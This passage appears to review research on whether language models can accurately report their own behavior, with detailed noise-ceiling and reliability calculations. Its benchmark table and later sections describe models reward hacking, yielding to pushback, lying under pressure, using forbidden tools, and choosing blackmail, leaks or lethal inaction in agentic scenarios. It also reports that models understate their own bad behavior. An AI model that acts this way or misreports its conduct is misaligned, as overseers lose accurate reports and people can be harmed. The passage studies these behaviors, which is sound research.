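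A model that agrees with contradictory statements is not describing itself accurately, but the failure may be specific to this type of question. The same model might do better if asked how many of 100 responses it would add a disclaimer to. Contreras raises a related concern, that a questionnaire may bring out a survey-taking persona that has little in common with how the model behaves in a chat. The statements and the short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, which fits that concern.

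The models are also not independent. Twelve of the 25 come from four developers, and models from the same developer share training data and methods. The study therefore contains less information than it would with 25 independent models, and the intervals should be somewhat wider. When Contreras removed one developer at a time, the correlation for verbosity varied from 0.20 to 0.47, but no correlation of at least 0.20 changed sign.

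He recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on ratings of its behavior rather than on its self-description. That is good advice if there are enough ratings. The ratings of deference have a reliability of 0.31, so they are a poor guide to which models are more deferential. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about nine times as many ratings.

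### Reliability in other questionnaire studies

Other studies that compare questionnaires with behavior have mostly examined the questionnaire's reliability. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. They reworded the items, changed the punctuation and reversed the order of the answer options. Rewording had little effect on most models' answers, but reversing the options had a large effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

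They then compared the test scores of 16 of the models with their behavior in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users. They averaged behavior over five runs but did not correct for its reliability. The correlations ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. Independent noise can't turn a positive relation into a negative one on average, so it doesn't explain the strongest negative results. With 16 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or larger in size to differ significantly from zero, so the weaker results are compatible with a modest positive or negative relation.

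Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoided sampling noise by reading off the probability that each of eight open models assigned to 520 possible responses to everyday questions. Earlier human ratings had linked many of these responses to values such as benevolence or traits such as agreeableness. The researchers used the probabilities to rank ten values and five personality traits for each model, then compared these rankings with those from questionnaires. Two questionnaires on the same values or traits agreed well, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Questionnaires and response probabilities agreed much less, at 0.11 to 0.31.

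The choice of responses is still a source of error. Song and colleagues found that the probabilities of responses linked to the same value were no more alike than those of randomly grouped responses. A different set of responses might therefore produce a quite different ranking of the values. If so, the reliability for new responses is close to zero, and even a perfect self-report would show little agreement with the measured behavior. The study is good evidence that a questionnaire won't predict these probabilities, but weaker evidence that the models misreport a stable tendency, because they may not have one.

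They also found a reason to distrust consistent self-reports. Models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item was about. When the researchers rewrote the items of a personality test to make the trait less obvious, the traits explained only 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%. Some of the original consistency probably came from models recognizing the trait.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured squared differences instead of correlations, so noise has a different effect. They scored 14 models on the Big Five traits twice, once from a questionnaire and once from decisions in short scenarios, and averaged the squared difference between the two scores over five traits and three runs. They calculated the difference separately for each run so that fluctuations would not cancel out, but this adds the run-to-run noise to the gap.

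The published averages can be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from noise. If a model's two scores were the same in every run, squaring the average differences between them would give exactly the reported gap. Any amount by which the reported gap exceeds that result comes from variation between runs. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, noise accounts for about 4% of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 36% for DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 0.505 is therefore a consistent difference between its questionnaire answers and its decisions.

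Yang and colleagues use a human gap of 0.445 as a reference point, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But people's average scores on the questionnaire and in the scenarios were almost identical, and squaring the differences between those averages gives only 0.014. The rest of the human gap presumably comes from individuals who scored higher on one measure than on the other, partly because of measurement error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap has a different source, because the model was consistently more conscientious on the questionnaire than in its decisions, by 1.31 points on a five-point scale, compared with an average difference of 0.18 for people.

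## How close to the ceiling do models' predictions of their own behavior come?

Contreras compared models with one another, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether each model can predict where its own behavior varies. They estimated a noise ceiling for every comparison. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions reached a median of 27% of the ceiling. Predictions based on the average behavior of other models reached 69%, so most of the models' shortfall was not due to noise. Predictions that models made from only a description of the situation are harder to judge, because the measured behavior may not carry over to new situations of the same kind.

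### Nine tests and twelve entries

The study covered six small or mid-size models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-nano, and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each frontier model ran with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries.

| Test | Behavior measured | Conditions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer under pushback | 23 exam subjects |
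| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 exam subjects |
| Reward hacking | Picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 exam subjects |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group, for example in loan decisions | 33 pairs of topic and group |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 scenarios |
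| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | 7 tasks |
| τ² transfer | Handing that customer over to a human | 7 tasks |
| MASK | Lying under pressure about something the model believes | 9 pairs of topic and prompt style |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or lethal inaction | 24 scenario variants |

Each rate was based on 20 questions per subject in the sycophancy and capability tests, 60 questions per subject in the reward hacking test, and only eight episodes per task in τ².

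Blandfort and Pawar used part of the data (for example, 34 of the 57 MMLU subjects) to choose prompts and settings, and scored the predictions once on the rest. For agentic misalignment, they reused the settings chosen on the other tests. Before scoring, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, of which nine held exactly and one held partly.

### How they set the ceilings

For each combination of model and test, Blandfort and Pawar simulated the reliability from the measured rates and used its square root as the ceiling.

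The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) defines a noise ceiling as the highest correlation that any predictor knowing only the condition could achieve. The same limit therefore applies to a model's self-report, another model's guess, and an average of other models' behavior. The post warns that estimates from split data are biased in small samples. Its author's neuroscience lab typically used the method with hundreds of images, far more than the 7 to 33 conditions here, and about 50 repetitions of each image.

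Blandfort and Pawar used a reliability cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. They first tried applying the cut-off to the lower end of the reliability's confidence interval, but this removed combinations with high ceilings only because they had few conditions and therefore wide intervals.

Five of the six combinations that were too noisy came from DiscrimEval, and the sixth came from τ² transfer. DiscrimEval scores the difference between two groups' rates, so its score includes the sampling error of both. With 50 samples per group, that difference has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, about as large as the real differences between conditions.

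Eight of the nine combinations in which the behavior never occurred involved frontier models. Excluding all nine removes the cases in which "I would never do that" was closest to the truth, so the averages over the remaining 93 combinations describe how well models predict behavior that they show at least occasionally.

### Scores before and after adjusting for noise

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation | Median share of ceiling |
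|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, description only | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, description only | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 shown those same rates | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Model asked about itself, exact items shown | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, exact items shown | 0.28 | 0.36 |
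| Other models' answers about themselves, exact items shown | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' average behavior | 0.53 | 0.69 |

One column is a mean and the other a median, so dividing one by the other does not give the average ceiling.

Seeing the exact items helped the models, but asking them about themselves instead of AI agents in general did not. Their score was 0.03 lower when the question was about themselves, with an interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Noise can't explain the lack of a large advantage, because both sets of answers are compared with the same measured rates. With a ceiling of 0.8, the upper end of that interval would correspond to a true advantage of only about 0.04.

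The score of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging the answers of about ten models, which cancels out many of their individual errors, while the 0.24 comes from one model at a time. In the fairer comparison between single models, a model's own answers kept their small advantage of 0.02.

Noise in the predictions explains little of their distance from the ceiling. Their split-half reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95, so correcting for this noise would raise the correlation from 0.24 to at most 0.27.

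The models also understated bad behavior. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their description-based reports about themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their reports about AI agents in general, a gap that measurement noise can't produce.

Frontier models were not measurably better than smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four tests that Blandfort and Pawar used for this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, but the interval of −0.12 to 0.17 does not rule out a real improvement.

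### Why the behavior must have been measurable

If a model's measured rates were mostly noise, nothing could predict them well. The noise in GPT-5.5's measured rates is independent of the noise in the other models' rates, so the other models' average can correlate with GPT-5.5's rates only through real differences between conditions. Apart from chance, that correlation can't exceed GPT-5.5's ceiling, and its square is a lower limit on the reliability of GPT-5.5's measured rates.

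| Test | Model's own prediction, exact items shown | Other models' average behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Capability | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| MASK | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| PropensityBench | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| τ² transfer | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| τ² policy | 0.11 | −0.09 |

On reward hacking, the average correlation of 0.89 implies a typical reliability of at least 0.79. The models' own predictions therefore reached at most about a third of their ceiling (0.29/0.89). The same calculation gives at most 27% for MASK and 55% for sycophancy. These limits hold even if the simulated ceilings are wrong.

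The argument is much weaker for the tests at the bottom of the table. A correlation of 0.31 implies only that reliability is at least about 0.1. On τ² policy, the other models' average predicted nothing, so the simulation is the only evidence that the differences between the seven tasks were real. The overall average of 0.53 combines tests where behavior was clearly measurable with tests where it may not have been.

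### How much is specific to one model

A model can predict its own behavior well just by knowing how AI models behave in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is not shared with the others:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / ceiling)²

The squared ceiling is the reliability, so dividing the correlation by the ceiling and squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variance that the other models' average accounts for. For Llama 3.3 70B on sycophancy, the correlation with the other models' average was 0.37. If the ceiling was 0.8, the ratio is 0.46, and the other models' average accounts for 21% of the reliable variance, with the remaining 79% specific to Llama.

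The estimates were about 0.04 for capability, 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for τ² transfer, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and 0.97 for τ² policy. On capability, the same subjects are hard for different models, so almost none of the pattern is specific to one model. A low score on capability therefore means that the model didn't predict even the pattern it shares with the others.

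The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add. Some of the individual variation may be stable but impossible for a model to report, and sampling error in the other models' average makes the share look larger. The 0.97 for τ² policy is especially doubtful, because with only seven tasks a correlation near zero can easily arise by chance. Blandfort and Pawar use the estimates only to rank the tests.

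They also used a *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two measures after removing what a third accounts for, to check whether models' predictions add anything to the other models' average. The partial correlation was 0.04 for the description-based self-report, with an interval that included zero, and 0.12 for predictions with the exact items shown (interval 0.05 to 0.20).

A partial correlation has a lower ceiling than an ordinary one. Removing the shared pattern takes away real variance but leaves all the noise. If c is the ordinary ceiling and r the correlation with the other models' average, a perfect self-report would be expected to have a partial correlation of

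√[(c² − r²) / (1 − r²)]

With the assumed ceiling of 0.8, that is 0.76 for Llama on sycophancy. For capability, the published averages imply only about 0.3. Blandfort and Pawar did not adjust the partial correlations for measurement noise, so 0.12 understates how much of the individual variation the models captured. The correlation is still small, and it doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model that reads the items carefully may notice something general that the other models' average misses.

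### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling does not account for how much the model could have predicted from the information it received. On the five single-turn tests, a model that is shown the items has everything that defines the condition. On the four agentic tests, it sees only the opening situation and has to predict a long interaction that also depends on a simulated customer or escalating pressure. A low score on the agentic tests may therefore reflect the difficulty of that prediction rather than poor self-knowledge.

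The problem for predictions from a description is that chemistry may look different from law partly because of the particular questions in the test. The other models' high correlation of 0.67 on sycophancy doesn't rule this out, because they answered the same questions. If a few chemistry questions had tempting wrong answers, all the models would have given way on them.

### Behavior on newly written scenarios

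Blandfort and Pawar also measured behavior again on new material. GPT-5.5 wrote 25 new scenarios for each condition from its description. They ran the tested model on each scenario twice, and another model graded the results. For DiscrimEval, they gave the model the same new case with different demographic details and compared its decisions.

The rates on the new scenarios correlated with the original rates at only 0.14 on average. The correlation varied widely between tests, from −0.15 for reward hacking and 0.01 for capability to 0.29 for sycophancy and 0.56 for agentic misalignment.

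Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce such a low average if the conditions really differ. In the pushback example, the true rates have a spread of 15 points across subjects and 30 points across the questions within a subject. If the new scenarios and the original questions came from the same pool, 20 original questions and 25 new scenarios with two runs each should yield a correlation of about 0.75.

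One explanation is that the new scenarios were poor substitutes for the originals. The best evidence is the correlation of 0.01 for capability. A model that does badly on 20 questions in a subject will usually do badly on 20 more, so a correlation this low suggests that GPT-5.5's questions didn't reproduce the relative difficulty of the subjects. The new scenarios also produced rates that were 11 points lower on average.

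Showing GPT-5.5 ten of the original items didn't help. The average correlation with these examples was 0.11, and the correlation on agentic misalignment fell from 0.56 to 0.27. GPT-5.5 copied the email inbox format but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to the harmful choice. Models behaved well in nearly all of these copies of the lethal scenario, although they behaved harmfully at rates of up to 85% in the original.

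The other explanation is that there may be little general disposition to report on. Suppose a model's true average rates in law, chemistry and the other subjects spread by only 5 points, while rates still spread by 30 points across questions within a subject. Then the correlation between old and new material should be about 0.24 even if the new scenarios are perfect substitutes. The original 20 questions would have a reliability of 0.54 for a claim about those exact questions, enough to pass the cut-off, but only 0.19 for a claim about the subject. The expected correlation for a perfect report about the subject would then be just 0.44.

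Consistent with this explanation, Kocielnik and colleagues found that when self-report and behavior came from separate conversations, they agreed only for behaviors anchored outside the immediate prompt, not for those that depend on context. Giving the models a persona made their self-reports more stable but did not make their behavior match those reports.

Both explanations probably apply, to different tests. The 0.56 on agentic misalignment shows that some differences carry over to new material. For sycophancy, we can't tell from the evidence which explanation applies. The obvious check is to use fresh MMLU questions from the same subjects, which would keep the format and the style of pushback unchanged. Experimenters could also have two sets of new scenarios written independently. If the rates from the two sets agreed with each other but not with the original rates, the new scenarios would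 be measuring a real tendency, but not the one the original test measured.

Blandfort and Pawar considered whether the models had described their behavior correctly, but in situations different from those tested. If so, their self-reports should have matched the new scenarios better than the original items. This happened only for DiscrimEval, where the correlation was 0.53 with the new scenarios and 0.35 with the original items. For reward hacking, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.18. However, this check depends on the quality of the new scenarios, which seems to have been poor for capability and reward hacking.

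### Which way the ceilings are wrong

Simulating from measured rates sets the ceiling too high, so self-reports look further from it than they are. But treating the differences between a subject's questions as chance lowers the ceiling for predictions about those exact questions.

The two errors combine in the pushback example, which has a 15-point spread across subjects and 20 questions run once each. If the simulated repeats are as large as the original test, the simulated ceiling is 0.88. The correct ceiling is 0.84 for description-based reports, which are about the subject in general, and 0.92 for predictions about the exact questions. Description-based reports are therefore slightly closer to their ceiling than the simulation implies, and predictions about the exact questions are slightly further from theirs.

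All six combinations that failed the cut-off because of noise had estimated ceilings between 0.50 and 0.70. Full-size repeats simulated from measured rates should give about 0.71 even when the conditions don't differ at all, so something else must have lowered the estimates. The simulated repeats may have been smaller than full size. Counting the differences between DiscrimEval's decision templates as chance may also explain why five of its combinations failed.

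None of this changes the main result. Suppose the simulation put a ceiling at 0.80 when it was really 0.66, the error to expect from full-size repeats when only the first bias applies. A score of 27% of the ceiling would become 33%, and the other models' 69% would become 84%. The order of the methods on any one combination can't change, because they all share its ceiling.

The model-specific share is more sensitive to the ceiling. If the true reliability is 0.5 and the other models' average correlates at 0.5, half of the reliable variation is specific to the model. With the simulated ceiling of 0.82, the formula gives a share of 0.63 instead.

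### Training changes the behavior being predicted

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four open models on records of the models' own behavior, drawn from a large set of yes-or-no questions about a model's views and inclinations. Answering "yes" expresses the behavior in question for some questions, while answering "no" expresses it for others. Each model had to predict how often it would answer "yes" to questions of a given kind. The researchers used these predictions and the actual answers to calculate how much more readily a model affirms a behavior when doing so requires a "yes" rather than a "no".

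The test used 40 categories of questions left out of the models' training. The ceiling was about 0.98, so noise had almost no effect on most of these scores.

| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
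| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models improved, but the training also changed how they answered the questions. Qwen's predictions afterwards matched its old behavior better than its new behavior, so scoring them against the training data would overstate its self-knowledge. Qwen is a clearer example than Llama. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but as they label the figures, its predictions fit its new behavior better. Researchers therefore have to measure behavior again after training.

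Before training, three of the four models predicted this tendency better than untrained models did on any of the nine main tests, even with the exact items shown. General knowledge of AI models doesn't obviously explain this, because the tendency hardly correlates across models. But without a score for other models' answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy came from self-knowledge.

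The gains from training mostly didn't transfer. Gemma's self-report on DiscrimEval improved from 0.00 to 0.41, but training also made Gemma's behavior more typical. As a result, the other models' average predicted Gemma better by 0.12. Subtracting that improvement leaves a gain of 0.29. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14. There was no consistent improvement on sycophancy or capability.

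Training on single responses, as Binder and colleagues did, raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its average correlation on the description-based self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a model already computes the relevant information about a single response when it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. In their view, no single prompt makes the model compute how often it behaves a certain way across many conversations, so training can only teach it that rate as a separate fact. They propose testing this by checking whether a simple classifier can predict these rates from the model's internal activity.

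## What is the ceiling when a disposition was not trained in?

Plunkett and colleagues inferred from a model's choices how much weight it puts on each attribute of the options, which is harder to estimate than a rate, and then asked the model for those weights. For weights they had trained in, the known targets limit how much noise the estimates can contain, but native weights have no such targets. After training in self-description, the models' reports correlated at about 0.7 with the estimates of their native weights. Without knowing how reliable those estimates are, the self-reports could be anything from fairly good to perfect.

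### Reports before and after training

To get a self-report, the experimenters showed the model a new pair of options for a character and asked for its five weights, on a scale from −100 to 100, instead of a choice. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so the model could not look back at its own choices.

They then trained the models to describe themselves. The training examples gave the target weights for 50 of the 100 characters as the right answers, and the test used the other 50. They repeated this with the two groups swapped and averaged the results. For the native weights, they trained on all 100 characters and tested on 100 new ones, with 100 choices per character instead of 50.

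| Weights | Model | Correlation with reports before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled | GPT-4o | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) |
| Instilled | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |
| Native | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Native | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For the two models together, the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.16 to 0.29 for instilled weights and 0.21 to 0.35 for native ones.

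The appendix describes how Plunkett and colleagues fitted the weights but gives no estimate of the weights' reliability. The intervals in the table don't provide one either, because they account only for chance in the 500 attributes being compared.

### Error without random responses

Plunkett and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 0, so the choices contain little randomness, but the fitted weights still contain error.

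In one of the paper's choices, the model picks between two central vacuum systems for Jason Bourne. The first has a bigger tank, a longer hose and slightly better filtration, and the second has more suction and makes less noise. If the model picks the second, this shows only that suction and noise together outweighed the other three attributes. The experimenters must estimate five weights from 50 such answers, and a different 50 pairs would give somewhat different estimates.

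They used *logistic regression*, which assumes that the chance of choosing the first option depends on a weighted sum of the differences between the two options' attributes, each expressed as a fraction of that attribute's range. The regression finds the weights that best predict the choices. A choice that goes against the weighted sum counts as random, even if the model would make it every time because of something else about the pair.

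The large-sample error formula for logistic regression gives a rough estimate of such weights' reliability. Suppose the levels of each attribute are evenly spread over its range and independent of each other, and the true weights average zero. If the true weights are large enough for about 82% of choices to follow the weighted sum, reliability is about 0.85 with 50 choices and 0.9 with 100. If only 66% of choices follow it, reliability is about 0.6 with 50 choices and just under 0.8 with 100. A model's self-reports are therefore much harder to check when its preferences are weak or inconsistent.

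Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem. If one set of weights predicts all 50 choices, doubling every weight raises the predicted probability of each choice, so ordinary logistic regression keeps increasing the weights and never converges. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this with a *prior*, a starting assumption that each weight is probably close to zero (here, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). The prior keeps the weights finite, but when the choices are very consistent, it largely determines how big they are.

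Perfectly consistent choices determine only the proportions between weights, not their overall size. A character with weights of 80 and −40 would make the same choices as one with 40 and −20. This matters little here because, with targets drawn evenly between −100 and 100, losing the overall size would by itself lower the correlation with the targets only to about 0.98.

More seriously, the model might not use a weighted sum at all. It might reject any condo with a ceiling below a certain height and choose among the rest on price. The regression would still produce a weight for ceiling height, and more choices would only make that misleading number more precise. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that only 40% of people weighed all the attributes when choosing between homes or movies. The others used shortcuts,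 such as considering a single attribute.

For language models, the weighted sum may be a better description. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a weighted sum to the choices of four families of models, and it correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. Two more flexible rules did hardly any better, at 80.5% and 80.6%. Plunkett and colleagues' instilled preferences should also fit a weighted sum well, because a weighted sum generated all the training examples, but native preferences may not.

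### What a known target adds

For the instilled weights, there are three sets of numbers: the targets, the weights that the model really uses after training, and the weights that the experimenters estimate from its choices. The targets contain no measurement error, so under the classical assumptions

correlation of estimated weights with targets = correlation of true weights with targets × √R

where R is the reliability of the estimated weights. The correlation between true weights and targets can't exceed 1, so √R must be at least as large as the correlation on the left. For GPT-4o, that correlation was 0.84, which puts R at 0.71 or higher. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.87, so R is at least 0.76.

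The true accuracy of the self-reports is the observed correlation divided by √R. For GPT-4o before training in self-description, the observed correlation is 0.54 and √R is at least 0.84, so the true correlation is at most 0.64. It would be 0.54 if the estimated weights contained no error. The same calculation gives a range of 0.50 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Noise therefore can't explain most of the gap between these reports and a perfect score.

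These limits are not in the paper. They are the worst case because they assume that the models learned the targets perfectly, so the whole shortfall from 1 is estimation error. More likely, training left some of the models' earlier preferences in place. In that case, the estimated weights are more reliable and the true correlations are closer to the observed ones. The 0.84 is also an estimate. If the 500 attributes were independent, its 95% interval would be about 0.81 to 0.86, and using the lower end would raise the limit for GPT-4o only from 0.64 to 0.67.

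If the estimated weights were just as reliable after the second round of training, the trained reports had a true correlation of at most 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly short of perfect.

The method also works on open models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. They kept training the largest one, which has 32 billion parameters, on choices and compared an early version with a later one. They did not train the models to describe themselves.

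| Version of Qwen3-32B | Estimated weights with targets | Lowest possible reliability | Reports with estimated weights | Highest possible true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The third and last columns are not in the paper. They are more approximate than the limits for GPT-4o because Atkinson and colleagues calculated a correlation over five attributes for each character and then averaged the correlations. But even if noise lowered the measured accuracy as much as it possibly could, the accuracy of the reports rose from at most 0.30 to at least 0.83, so better measurement of the later version's choices can't account for the increase.

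They also found that the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative correlations between reports and choices, although these models had learned to choose well. Independent noise can't make a positive correlation negative on average, so something in the training must have made their reports tend to contradict their choices.

### A stored fact or a reading of the decision?

A study could go beyond a lower limit if it also published the correlation between reports and targets. Suppose the reports are related to the targets only through the weights that the model now uses. Then

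R = (reports with estimated weights) × (targets with estimated weights) / (reports with targets)

The accuracy of the reports and the success of the training cancel out, which leaves the reliability. For instance, if the correlation between GPT-4o's untrained reports and the targets were 0.50, R would be 0.54 × 0.84 / 0.50, or 0.91.

But that assumption may well be false. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on choices could also have stored a fact about the preferences, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings". The model could then repeat that fact without drawing on whatever drives its decisions, and its reports might match the targets better than its choices do. This is an even greater concern after training in self-description, because that training used the targets as the right answers, rather than the weights the model had learned. Plunkett and colleagues did this deliberately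 because they worried that a model could otherwise improve just by learning to report where common sense had pulled its choices away from the target.

To look for evidence inside the models, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Qwen3 models, each on one new character, starting from either the early or the late version. All the models chose well, but only those built on the late version described their preferences accurately. The researchers then scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. The accurate models therefore seem to use some of the same stored information for both tasks, which counts against the idea that their reports rely on a completely separate fact. This comparison doesn't depend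 on the exact value of any fitted weight, because the researchers used those values only to sort the models into groups.

### Native weights have no such limit

Nobody trained the models to have particular preferences about Jean Valjean's breakfast cereal, so the fitted weights can be compared only with the models' reports. Dividing the observed correlations by √R for a few possible values of the unknown reliability R shows how much the corrected correlations depend on it. This calculation is not in the paper.

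| Native weights | Observed | If R = 0.60 | If R = 0.80 | If R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, before training | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, before training | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, after training | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

If the reliability of the behavioral measurement were 0.60, GPT-4o's trained reports would be nearly perfect, but if it were 0.95, they would still leave almost half of the variance in the native weights unexplained.

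As with the other models' averages in Blandfort and Pawar's study, the square of the observed correlation is a lower limit on reliability, so a correlation of 0.71 shows that R is at least 0.50. But if R were exactly 0.50, the reports would be perfect. So this limit, unlike the one from a known target, doesn't show how good the reports are beyond what the observed correlation already shows.

A model's native weights could be less reliable than its instilled weights, even though they are estimated from 100 choices instead of 50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of choices would by itself raise GPT-4o's minimum reliability from 0.71 to 0.83. But the instilled weights came from training on perfectly consistent examples, while a model may have only a faint and irregular preference about, for example, which cereal suits Jean Valjean.

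General knowledge could also be very useful for guessing a model's native preferences, though it was almost useless for guessing the random weights instilled by fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the reports of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest Qwen3 model described their native preferences better than chance before training, and suspect that the models used common sense both to choose and to report.

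Common sense could make a model's reports fairly accurate, because the direction of a preference is often obvious. Four of the five vacuum attributes are desirable, and one, noise, is not. Suppose all native preferences were like this, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a model reported every direction correctly but picked the sizes at random. Its reports would correlate with the true weights at 0.66. If it instead reported every size exactly but left out the minus signs, the correlation would be only 0.35. Part of the rise from 0.46 to 0.71 could therefore come from learning to put a minus sign in front of the attributes that the model avoids. This is easy to check by correlating the sizes without their signs.

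### What split halves have shown elsewhere

The missing reliability is also easy to estimate with a split-half method. Researchers could divide the 100 native choices per character into two halves, fit the weights to each half separately, and correlate the two sets of weights. The halves must contain different pairs of options, or the estimate will miss the error that comes from the choice of pairs.

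Others have made this check on fitted weights, with very different results. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models judged which of two responses was better and also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The researchers fitted weights that predicted each model's overall verdicts from these comparisons. Across attributes, the weights from two halves of the data correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the model, which gives reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99 for the full data.

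*JudgeProfile* shows that a language model can have stable decision weights, but it used about 50,000 pairs of responses, or 575 per weight. Plunkett and colleagues had 10 choices per weight for the instilled preferences and 20 for the native ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliabilities of the model judges would fall to between 0.15 and 0.56 with 10 choices per weight. That range is probably too low for the condo experiment, because many of the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* overlap, such as verbosity and level of detail, which makes their effects hard to separate. Still, a much smaller study can't be assumed to reach the high reliabilities in *JudgeProfile*.

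At the other extreme, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated chatbot responses. It estimated how much each person rewarded each of 12 features, including length, lists and refusals. Half of the people had six or fewer conversations, with up to four responses to compare in each. When each person's conversations were randomly split in half, the estimates from the two halves correlated across people at just 0.02 on average. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

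A statistical model that analyzed everyone together found stable differences between people for five of the 12 features, with the largest differences for length. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that people have firm beliefs about their preferences but no firm preferences. Chen and colleagues then simulated people with differences of the estimated size and gave them the same number of conversations. The two halves of the simulated data correlated at only 0.01 to 0.04, so a result near zero is expected even when people have real and stable preferences. Reliability this low puts the ceiling on a self-report's measured accuracy at about 0.2, even for someone who knows their own preferences perfectly.

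They avoided the problem by analyzing all the ratings together instead of relying on individual weights. They let the effect of length depend on how often a person had asked for shorter or longer answers in other conversations. People who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. In a linear regression like this one, noise in the ratings makes the estimated effect less precise but doesn't pull it toward zero. Experimenters could similarly use the weights that language models report to predict the models' individual choices. This would show whether the reports contain information about the choices, but not how close the reports are to perfectly accurate.

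### Close choices

Many studies ask only for the attribute that mattered most, not for weights. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products. The options had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The model gave its choice and named the attribute that mattered most to it in the same line. Freedman and Toni defined the *driver* as the attribute that contributed most to the choice according to the fitted weights. The named attribute matched the driver in 61.0% of responses.

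A perfect self-report could not have reached 100% on this score. Freedman and Toni identified the driver of the choice that the weighted sum predicted, but the model chose the other option in 19.6% of responses. In those cases, an honest reason should name something in favor of the option the model chose, which can't be the driver of the opposite choice, so the ceiling is about 80%. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the model named the driver in 76% of those. The paper doesn't report the 80% or the 76% figure.

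In a further analysis, they took the driver for the option the model actually chose and sorted the responses by the driver's lead over the next attribute. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of responses with the smallest lead, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

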